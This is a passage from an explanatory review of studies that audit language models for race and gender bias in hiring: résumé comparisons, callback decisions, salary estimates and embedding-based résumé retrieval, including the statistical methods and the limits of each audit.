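Some auditors avoid judging individual candidates. In a 2024 study of résumé search, Wilson and Caliskan matched résumés to jobs by occupation category. This method is consistent and takes little effort, but it does not distinguish a new graduate from an experienced worker in the same field, and it classifies a capable career changer as unsuitable.

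Other auditors have a model write résumés at a specified level of quality, as Cyberey and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. Each résumé is labeled with the level the researchers requested, but a recruiter might not find the "high" résumés stronger.

A model can also supply the labels. For *AutoScreen-FW*, Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima (2026) collected 1,655 résumés from a Japanese job-hunting site but could not obtain recruiters' verdicts on them, which companies keep confidential. They had three OpenAI models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and o3) classify each résumé as high or low quality, and used each model's answers as a separate set of labels. The three models disagreed on 39 percent of the résumés. A fourth model, GPT-5-mini, had an accuracy of 0.69 when scored against GPT-5.2's labels, 0.74 against o3's and 0.84 against GPT-5.1's.

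The choice of labels also changed which model scored higher. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model given sample résumés chosen to suit each set of labels, scored higher than GPT-5-mini against GPT-5.1's labels and lower against the other two sets. Xu and colleagues argue that using several models reflects the way recruiters disagree. Using several does expose the uncertainty, but three models from one company may also share preferences, and any preference the labelling model shares with the audited model would count as accuracy.

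Some evidence does support using a model to judge who is qualified. *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) compared the choices of eight recruiters with those of a model. Recruiters who sided with the majority more often also agreed with the model more often, which the paper presents as strong support for this use. Eight recruiters is a small sample, though, and a model that matches the majority's choices will also reproduce any bias that most recruiters share.

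### Résumés with a known order

Castleman and colleagues built pairs of résumés whose order follows from the job description, so that nobody has to judge the candidates. Their method rests on two axioms. Let *R(c)* be the set of candidate *c*'s qualifications that are relevant to the job:

*If R(c) contains everything in R(d) and more, c ranks above d.*

*If R(c) = R(d), c and d rank equally.*

The researchers collected 186 job descriptions, mostly in technology, from the recruiting platform Greenhouse. Language models sorted each description into required and preferred qualifications and wrote a base résumé with exactly the required qualifications. The researchers then removed one to three required qualifications at random to make a weaker résumé, or added one to three preferred ones to make a stronger résumé. To make equally qualified pairs, they reworded the base résumé without changing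 its qualifications and gave the two versions different signals of race or gender. These signals were either names or explicit indicators, such as an award from a professional association for the candidate's group.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a set of résumés, because a model may prefer its own writing. The researchers read 80 of the résumé pairs and found minor errors in four. They discarded pairs that differed only trivially, which left 6,809.

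Nine models from 2024 and 2025 then compared the candidates in each pair and could choose either one or abstain. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the model chose the better candidate. Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it abstained. The table gives criterion validity from the easiest comparisons (*k* = 3) to the hardest (*k* = 1). In each cell, the first figure is for the résumés Claude wrote and the second is for those Gemini wrote.

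| Model | k = 3 | k = 2 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.87 / 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.83 / 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.74 / 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.73 / 0.84 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.84 / 0.93 | 0.66 / 0.73 |
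| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.86 / 0.97 | 0.74 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 / 0.88 | 0.66 / 0.77 | 0.44 / 0.50 |

When the candidates differed by three qualifications, five of the nine models chose the stronger one at least 95 percent of the time on both sets. No model did when they differed by only one. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.50 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, no better than a coin toss, but about 93 percent of their errors were abstentions, and they rarely chose the weaker candidate. Deciding Llama 3.3 70B's abstentions by coin toss would raise its score to about 0.70. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model that chose the weaker candidate in most of its errors.

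The two kinds of validity have to be read together, because a model that always abstained would have perfect discriminant validity and no criterion validity. For software engineering jobs, Gemma 3 12B scored 0.96 on unequal pairs but only 0.37 on equal ones, because it usually chose someone even when the candidates were equally qualified. Llama 3.3 70B tended to abstain even when one candidate was more qualified, and scored 0.72 on unequal pairs and 0.96 on equal ones. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 0.94 on both.

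Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with anonymized résumés that people had posted on Reddit, to see whether the results depended on using machine-written ones. For software engineering, average criterion validity fell by 0.09 and abstentions on unequal pairs rose by 0.10. Claude Sonnet 4's validity fell from 0.97 to 0.92 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.72 to 0.43. The researchers had added any missing requirements to these résumés, changed the qualifications as before and reworded the text, so the models could do even worse on unedited applications.

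### Who the models favoured among equals

When Castleman and colleagues made the models choose between equally qualified candidates, the models chose White men least often. They tended to favour women over men and Black candidates over White candidates. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. For a sales job that required German, the differences were smaller or reversed.

When the models could abstain, the result depended on the signal. With names alone, they chose White men over an equally qualified rival almost as often as Black women, in 10 percent of comparisons against 12 percent. With explicit signals, the rates were 14 percent for White men, 22 for White women, 24 for Black men and 25 for Black women, so the widest gap was 11 points. But an explicit signal may not be as irrelevant as the second axiom requires. A model could reasonably count a leadership award as an achievement,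 and it might treat an award from an association for White men as unusual because such associations are rare.

The averages also hide differences between jobs. For nurse practitioners, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the Black candidate in 37 percent of mixed pairs and the White candidate in 14 percent, a gap of 23 points. For wind turbine technicians, GPT-4o-mini favoured White candidates by 4 points. According to the paper's appendix, models also favoured White applicants for software engineering when they could abstain. But the appendix gives identical figures for race and gender in that job, which looks like a copying error, so the claim has no reliable support.

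Unequal pairs test whether mistakes harm qualified people in some groups more than in others, which a name experiment leaves open. Castleman and colleagues counted a mistake whenever the model failed to choose the better candidate, and grouped the mistakes by the weaker candidate's race and gender. The error rate ranged from 39 percent when the weaker candidate was a White man to 46 percent when she was a Black woman, and Castleman and colleagues describe the rates as similar. They do not explain why these rates are so much higher than the models' average error rate in the table above, which is only about 15 percent.

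Castleman and colleagues suggest that training meant to remove bias against minorities may have overcorrected. Their experiment is consistent with this, but they did not compare models before and after such training.

### The November 2026 audit

Roy and colleagues compared answer formats using 210 résumés built with Castleman and colleagues' method. For each of the 14 jobs, they chose three required and three preferred qualifications, and GPT-5.6 wrote a baseline résumé. Each job had 15 résumés, consisting of the baseline, one version for every combination of required qualifications removed, and one for every combination of preferred qualifications added. Each of the four models judged every résumé 20 times.

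Roy and colleagues also asked 15 experts in the relevant fields to compare the baseline with versions that differed by one qualification. Of the 186 judgements, 79.6 percent agreed with the intended order; in the rest, the experts thought the edit made no difference or had the opposite effect. The correlation between their judgements and the intended order was 0.561, where 1 would be a perfect match. The baseline always appeared on the left and the form highlighted the edits, which made agreement easy. The intended order is therefore an imperfect label, but a better one than a quick verdict on a whole résumé.

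The models also missed single changes. With one requirement missing, scores on a 0-to-100 scale fell in 11 to 14 of the 14 jobs, depending on the model. GPT-OSS-120B shortlisted candidates less often in ten jobs, while Nemotron-3-Ultra did so in none.

The researchers then gave each résumé 80 Indian names, with surnames either from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, or from outside them. They found no statistically significant difference in scores or shortlisting between the two categories, but individual pairs of names could still differ sharply. For a software job with two requirements missing, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar", a name from the protected category, 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78, on either side of the model's usual shortlisting cut-off of 73. For a senior legal job, Nemotron-3-Ultra gave a name from the protected category 78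 and one from outside it 55. Because the researchers picked these cases afterwards from thousands of scores, they show that a model's scoring can be erratic but aren't evidence that it favours either category.

A parallel test used 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or South Asian people in the United States. The résumés had known qualifications, so the researchers could compare the names on both a fully qualified applicant and one who lacked three requirements. Three models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 between pairs of groups after correction for the number of comparisons. Its median score for one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé was 85 with South Asian women's names and 78 with Hispanic men's. Both scores are far above that model's cut-off of 56, so the gap would matter mainly under a quota.

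### What nested qualifications leave out

Castleman and colleagues' first axiom applies only when one candidate has every qualification the other has. If one applicant knows SQL but not automated testing, and another the reverse, the axiom does not rank them. Suppose a job lists ten relevant qualifications and each applicant has an independent 50 percent chance of holding each one. The probability that one applicant has all of the other's qualifications, including cases where the two sets are identical, is 2 × 0.75¹⁰ − 0.5¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Real qualifications tend to occur together, which would raise the figure, but many real choices would still involve weighing different strengths against each other. The method therefore gives certainty only about the easier comparisons, and a model that passes may still handle the others badly.

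Models do weigh some skills much more heavily than others in such trade-offs. Roy and colleagues estimated that, with GPT-OSS-120B, an applicant for a mid-level software job lost about 20 points for lacking database skills and about 4 for lacking automated testing. The model would therefore rank an applicant without automated testing well above one without database skills, but the axioms don't show whether that ranking is right.

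Even in nested pairs, it is not always certain which candidate is better qualified. In one of Castleman and colleagues' pairs, the job required a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". One résumé listed a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models abstained, which counted as an error, but an applicant with enough work experience would have met the requirement without the degree. In another pair, the stronger candidate's advantage was a sentence claiming technical curiosity and passion. Six of nine models ignored that sentence, and many recruiters might do the same.

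*MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, instead uses a borderline candidate. The applicant for a project manager's job has the right experience but only an internal certificate, and the employer prefers a formal one, so ratings of 3 and 4 out of 5 are both defensible. If a model regularly gives 3 to one group and 4 to another, it has treated them unequally, and the auditor doesn't need to decide which rating is correct. This method covers the close cases that nested pairs miss, but it has no correct rating to compare against, so it cannot show which group's rating was wrong.

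Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), who work for Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, measured the trade-offs directly in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. They created 10,800 freelancer profiles covering every combination of features such as skills, experience, price, reputation and name. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated each profile against 16 project descriptions. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one added to the score. Too little experience and a lack of completed projects lowered the score most, while gender and ethnicity made little difference on average. But the effect of the other features on the score varied with the freelancer's apparent gender and ethnicity.

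A test on nested pairs could miss this kind of difference. Suppose a model adds 2 points for a man's experience, 1 point for a woman's, and 1.5 points for a certificate held by either. Each qualification raises the score, so the model ranks every nested pair of men or of women correctly. But it scores experience above a certificate for men and below one for women. Hoffmann and colleagues' design can reveal such a difference, though deciding which weighting is right would still require evidence about who does the job well.

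## Experiments that change the name on one application at a time

In the simplest name experiments, the model sees each application on its own. It rates the candidate, accepts or rejects them, or estimates a salary for them.

### Studies of models from 2023 and 2024

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, covered far more than hiring. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as making a job offer, approving a mortgage or granting parole, with "yes" always the better outcome for the person. Combining nine ages, three genders and five racial groups gave 9,450 questions, which they put to Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They measured the effect of each characteristic on a scale of log odds, where the odds are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of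 "no":

*discrimination score = log odds of "yes" for a group − log odds of "yes" for a 60-year-old White man*

A score of +1 means that if the 60-year-old White man has a 50 percent chance of a "yes", the other group has a 73 percent chance. Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, favoured other racial groups over White people, and disadvantaged people over 60. When names replaced explicit statements of race and gender, the racial effects became much smaller, and the advantage for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

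An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to write an email telling a job applicant the outcome of their application, but did not specify the outcome. Their 820 templates combined 41 job descriptions (one of which left the job open), four statements about the applicant's qualifications and five wordings. They filled the templates with 300 first names and used a classifier to sort more than two million emails into acceptances and rejections. The gap in acceptance rates between the most and least accepted groups ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points across the models. They describe acceptance rates as uniformly lowest for Hispanic men, but their main comparison shows this for only three of the five models.

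These averages include many decisions that a name was unlikely to change. Mistral 7B accepted about 98 percent of both White men and White women described as highly qualified, and almost nobody described as not qualified. Among White applicants described as "somewhat qualified", it accepted 53 percent of men and 43 percent of women. Averaged over all templates, this 10-point gap shrinks to 2.3 points.

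Gaebler and colleagues used the 801 real teaching applications from Texas. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, and asked language models for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. Across the models they tested, women received moderately higher ratings than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally received higher ratings than White applicants. The racial differences were smaller in models made by Mistral. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interview transcripts, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

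The study's published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that the differences come from post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a trained model's behaviour, partly to correct bias. Its *Supplemental Material* extends the test to eleven models and converts the ratings into hiring rates. The gaps are a few percentage points, and largest when the employer accepts only the highest ratings. One model, Mixtral 8x7B, gave no usable answer for about a quarter of the applications, and did so 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian applicants than for White ones. An employer whose software discarded these applications would reject a larger share of Asian applicants than of White ones for this reason, even though the model had not given the discarded applications low ratings.

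Gaebler and colleagues also removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the real applications. The ratios between the groups' selection rates barely changed, so the model's reaction to names was probably not the main reason for the differences among real applicants. The remaining differences could reflect qualifications or other clues to group membership, since a simple statistical model could still predict the applicants' race and gender accurately from the redacted text.

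### Women favoured, Black men not

For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated about 361,000 résumés of invented applicants for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew work experience, education and skills at random from real-world distributions, then assigned each résumé a name at random. The résumés were not paired, so the comparison relies on the groups being equally qualified on average. GPT-3.5 scored every résumé from 0 to 100.

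Women scored 0.45 points higher than men, and Black applicants scored 0.07 points lower than White applicants. The overall racial gap is small because Black women scored higher than White women, while Black men scored lower than White men. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

A difference of a third of a point on a 100-point scale matters only if it moves someone across a cut-off. GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five, so a small difference in the average can come from a few applicants whose scores change by five points. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than White men, White women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

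In 2025 the researchers published an expanded version in *PNAS Nexus* that added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. In their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they report that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men below White men. An audit that measures race and gender bias separately can miss this pattern.

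### Fourteen models and a one-word answer

In June 2026, Gao and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of models. They took about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. Each model was given one candidate at a time, along with the employer's name and the job's title, location and posting date, but not the text of the advertisement. It answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

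GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of these pairs. Such pairs add equally to both groups' selection rates, so they cannot affect the gap between them. The gap comes entirely from the 1,396 discordant pairs, in which only one candidate got a "yes". That candidate had the White name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443:

*callback gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names*

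McNemar's test asks whether chance could have produced so uneven a split. If race made no difference, each discordant pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and about 698 would favour each group. With *b* for the pairs that favour one group and *c* for those that favour the other, the test statistic is:

*χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 = 185.6*

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than one time in twenty, so a value of 185.6 means the split is almost certainly real.

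Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. GPT-4o-mini said "yes" to 48 percent of candidates and favoured Black names by 0.61 points. The Z test, which treats the two groups as separate samples, gives about 1.3, which chance could easily explain. McNemar's test gives 23.2, because it leaves out the 23,116 pairs in which both candidates got the same answer. Differences between jobs and between résumés account for most of the variation in the answers, and they cancel out within each pair.

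The four pairs for each posting could still resemble one another, for example if the model reacted to names only in sales jobs. The 24,024 pairs would then contain less information than the same number of independent pairs. To account for this, Gao and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty by drawing 6,006 whole postings at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gap, 2,000 times in all. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the middle 95 percent of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Treating every pair as independent gives the same interval, so similarity between pairs from the same posting hardly affected the uncertainty in this case.

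Names can create the same problem because the same names recur across thousands of pairs, so a few unusual ones could drive the result. Gao and colleagues did not adjust for this. Gaebler and colleagues clustered their standard errors by the real application behind each set of versions and also estimated a separate effect for every name. These name effects were small, and including them hardly changed the gaps between groups.

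The table gives Gao and colleagues' results. They date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but the table uses 2025, the year Anthropic released it. An asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Model | Year | "Yes" rate in the race test | Only the White name got "yes" | Only the Black name got "yes" | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
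| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | 0.35 for Black names* | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | 428 | 467 | 0.16 for Black names* | 0.53 for women |
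| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | 0.37 for Black names | 0.03 for women* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.16 for Black names* | 0.68 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | 404 | 571 | 0.70 for Black names | 0.41 for women |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | 786 | 881 | 0.40 for Black names | not reported |
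| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | 543 | 792 | 1.04 for Black names | 0.63 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | 0.14 for Black names* | 0.11 for men* |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, and none favoured White names. With fourteen tests, one or two may come out significant by chance. Correcting for this leaves seven models, because the gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are no longer significant.

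The gender test compared 48,048 pairs per model, each a man and a woman with names associated with the same race. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women. The largest gap, 5.80 points in favour of women, came from Claude 3 Haiku, whose answer was "yes" for only a quarter of the candidates. If that rate covers men and women together, the impact ratio for men is about 0.79, just below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Every other gap in the table gives a ratio well above 0.8.

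A model can respond to names and still show a gap near zero. GPT-OSS-120B gave different answers to the two candidates in 12 percent of the race pairs, but almost as many of these pairs favoured the White name as the Black one. Changing the name decided whether some applicants got a phone screen, although neither race gained overall. Some of these reversals may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt even when random sampling is switched off. Comparing White names with other White names would have shown how many reversals had nothing to do with race, but Gao and colleagues report no such comparison.

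The result for GPT-OSS-120B is also hard to interpret because the model's output was "yes" for 13 percent of candidates in the race test and 45 percent in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt and the same kind of profile. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### Whether the bias reversed between generations

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between model generations, and they attribute this to changes in post-training. With their prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo certainly behaved differently from the thirteen later models. But it is the only 2023 model in their audit, and other designs give different results for GPT-3.5:

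| Study | What GPT-3.5 produced | Gender result | Race result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to a phone screen | Favoured men by 1.92 points | Favoured White names by 2.12 points |
| Gaebler and colleagues | A rating from 1 to 5 | Favoured women | Favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants over White ones |
| An, Huang and colleagues | A score from 0 to 100 | Favoured women by 0.45 points | Favoured White men over Black men by 0.30 points, and Black women over White women by 0.16 |
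| An, Acquaye and colleagues | An acceptance or rejection email | Favoured women by 2.3 points | Favoured White names over Black names by 0.4 points, with Hispanic women accepted most and Hispanic men least |

Only Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured men. The closest match to their result on race is the disadvantage of Black men in the résumé scores, but Black women had an advantage in those scores. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* points to a similar conflict between two other résumé studies that used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found none.

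OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5-turbo under the same general name, which further complicates the comparison. Gaebler and colleagues used the January 2024 version. Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023 but do not identify the version. If they used the general name and it pointed to the latest version, they audited the same model as Gaebler and colleagues, and their audit contains no 2023 model. The difference between the two results would then come only from the applications and the prompt.

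Other models from 2023 already showed the pattern that supposedly came later. Claude 2.0 favoured women and people who were not White in Tamkin and colleagues' test. Gaebler and colleagues found that women did better than men across a set of models that included Claude 2 and Mistral 7B. In *JobFair*, Wang and Wu (2024) tested ten models available by June 2024 and found that seven put men at a significant disadvantage in at least one industry.

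The other half of the claim, that models released since 2024 do not disadvantage Black applicants, is also doubtful. An, Huang and colleagues' expanded study tested five models, several of them from 2024, and most of the five scored Black men below White men. Gao and colleagues report the race gap for men and women together, so an advantage for Black women could cancel out a penalty for Black men in their data.

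GPT-3.5-turbo was also exceptionally lenient, accepting 91 percent of candidates. A name can change the outcome only when the decision is close, as Mistral 7B's emails showed. GPT-3.5-turbo's close decisions involved roughly the weakest tenth of candidates, while Claude 3 Haiku's involved candidates near the top quarter. Part of the difference between the models may therefore come from their different acceptance rates. A fairer comparison would have each model score the candidates and then accept the same share for every model.

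Gao and colleagues add that models that favour Black names tend to favour women, and they take this as a sign that post-training affects both. The correlation between the racial and gender gaps, calculated from their table, is only about 0.3 across the thirteen models with gender data. Without GPT-3.5-turbo it is −0.07, so the later models show no such relationship.

Their results do support the narrower claim that models released since 2024, when asked for a one-word decision on a short profile, tended to favour Black names and women slightly or showed no clear preference. Testing the reversal itself would require asking several 2023 models, in identified versions, more than one kind of question. This is getting harder as companies withdraw old models, and OpenAI has already retired GPT-3.5.

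### Salary estimates

An applicant who passes the screen may still get a lower offer. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked models to estimate what a candidate should earn. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés from 24 occupational categories and made twelve versions of each, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White. Work history, education and skills stayed the same. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, a large DeepSeek model, and smaller models from Meta's Llama family and from Mistral. They had each model play two roles, a regular recruiter under time pressure and a senior expert trained in fairness.

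When the researchers told the models to consider the whole profile, all five estimated higher average salaries for the male versions in both roles. The gap ranged from 0.98 to 2.82 percent of the average for the female versions, or $756 to $2,715 a year. It remained positive under 48 ways of analysing the data. Describing the senior expert in the prompt as trained in fairness did not consistently narrow the gap.

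But the versions differed in more than their names. A male version might describe a "decisive" technical lead, and a female version an "empathetic" people manager. The researchers chose these descriptions to match how people often write about men and women. An employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager, so the full gap does not measure the models' response to gender alone.

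To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés with White and Black names and combined both male and female identity headers (name, title and pronouns) with both male-coded and female-coded wording. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the average salary for the original female versions. A positive figure means a higher salary for men or for male-coded wording, and an asterisk marks an effect that is not statistically significant.

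| Model and role | Male header, same wording | Male-coded wording, same header | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, regular recruiter | −0.41* | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek, regular recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama, regular recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, regular recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | −0.19* | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | +0.45* | +1.51 | +1.96 |
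| Llama, senior expert | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, senior expert | +0.47* | +2.85 | +3.32 |

The wording raised the estimate in all eight cases. The header raised it in only four, where it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the total gap. For GPT-4o-mini, the header had no detectable effect in either role, so the evidence that this model prices men higher comes from the wording. Keita and colleagues could not repeat the test on GPT-3.5 after its retirement.

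Racial differences in salary varied much more from model to model. For the regular recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant with GPT-3.5, but none were with Llama. Asian versions ranked highest on average, and White and Native American versions lowest. But the affiliations mentioned also differed between groups, and some versions mentioned a second language, which an employer might value. In a separate check, four models labeled the White versions as White only 8 percent of the time, and most of their other answers were that they could not tell. The low rank of the White versions may therefore reflect the lack of a clear minority signal or a second language more than a reaction to White applicants.

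### When callbacks and salaries favour different groups

DeepSeek's models are the clearest example of a conflict between decisions about whom to advance and how much to pay. In Gao and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.1 advanced women 2.12 percentage points more often than men. In Keita and colleagues' test, a DeepSeek model in the role of a regular recruiter estimated a salary 1.47 percent higher for a man than for a woman with an identically worded résumé. Suppose an employer used one model that behaved in both ways to consider 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women. At the "yes" rate in Gao and colleagues' gender test, about 471 women and 449 men would get a phone screen, but the women would then receive lower salary estimates.

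GPT-4o-mini shows no detectable conflict between its advancement decisions and its salary estimates when only the name, title and pronouns change. It advanced women 1.85 points more often and estimated about 1 percent more for the male versions in the main salary study, but that salary gap came from the wording, and Gao and colleagues' profiles contained no such wording.

Even for DeepSeek, the comparison combines two experiments that used different résumés and prompts, and possibly different versions of the model. The tasks also differ, because a callback decision is about what the employer should do, while a salary estimate can be read as a prediction of what the candidate would earn. A model that has learned from its training text that men earn more might estimate a higher salary for the man without judging him to be the better worker. The woman would still be worse off if the employer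 used the estimate to set her pay.

Salary estimates do not always favour men. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit that reviews earlier work, describes a study by Nghiem and colleagues (2024) that used over 750,000 prompts. In that study, both hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women's names. To find out how a system treats women, an auditor would have to test the model, the résumés and each decision that the employer plans to use.

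### Tests of current models

The newest model in Gao and colleagues' audit dates from April 2026. Nobody appears to have published a single-candidate hiring audit of the leading models that followed, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. The audit also relied heavily on smaller, cheaper versions, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Gao and colleagues turned off the reasoning that GPT-5.4-mini can do before it answers, so the small gaps they found for it may not hold when reasoning is on. Keita and colleagues published in November 2026 but tested even older models.

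In the most recent test, from November 2026, Roy and colleagues found no significant differences between American names in three of four open-weight models, and several in the fourth. Vohra and Ravikiran's 2026 experiment, reported in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, made 36 comparisons specified in advance, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only by name. None remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. An experiment with a small sample could still miss gaps of the size that Gao and colleagues detected, most of which were below two percentage points.

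## Experiments in which candidates are compared with each other

When a model rates applicants one at a time, a slight preference for one group often doesn't show in the scores. Suppose a model favours women by a twentieth of a point on a scale from 1 to 10. An equally good man and woman will usually both get an 8. But if the employer shows the model both résumés and asks for the better one, the model has to pick one, and that twentieth of a point can decide every close contest. Comparison also adds another possible cause for the model's choice, because one résumé has to come first in the prompt and the order affects which one models pick.

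Some employers' software compares applicants without putting them in the same prompt. It scores each résumé against the job description and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

### Ranking résumés by similarity

This kind of search, called retrieval, relies on an embedding model. Unlike a chat model, an embedding model does not write an answer. It turns a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software then compares each résumé's vector with that of the job description:

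*cosine similarity = sum of the products of matching numbers / (length of one vector × length of the other)*

If the job's vector is (0.6, 0.8), a résumé at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and a résumé at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.6, so the first résumé ranks higher. Dividing by the vectors' lengths changes nothing here because all three have a length of 1.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models built on Mistral 7B. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. Each résumé appeared under 80 first names, 20 each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men, always with the surname Williams. For every job description, they selected the 10 percent of applications in that occupation that were most similar to it. The smallest pool,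 for secondary school teachers, had 20 résumés under 80 names, or 1,600 applications, so they selected 160 for each job description.

A chi-square test then checked whether the selected résumés were split evenly between groups. With 160 places, an even split is 80 White and 80 Black names. If the actual split were 95 to 65, the statistic would be:

*χ² = (95 − 80)² / 80 + (65 − 80)² / 80 = 5.6*

This is above the 3.84 needed for statistical significance, so the split would count as a preference for White names.

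There were 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. White names had a significant advantage in 23 of them (85.1 percent). Men's names had the advantage in 14 tests and women's names in three, and the other ten showed no significant difference. White men's names had an advantage over Black men's names in all 27.

The 85 percent is the share of tests that favored White names, not the share of selected résumés that had them, and a test counts the same whether the gap is large or small. Wilson and Caliskan blur this distinction in their summary for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), where they write that résumés with Black men's names were "selected 0% of the time" compared with White men's. The 0 percent means that no test found a preference for Black men, but some of their résumés could still have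 reached the top 10 percent.

The result also depends on which names the researchers chose. In the main experiment, they used White names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were about as common as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names having the advantage in 14 of the 27 tests and White names in six. The main result may therefore reflect how often the models had encountered a name more than the race it signals. Applicants with rare names would be worse off under either explanation, but the experiment does not show that race accounts for the whole gap.

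### How stable the rankings are

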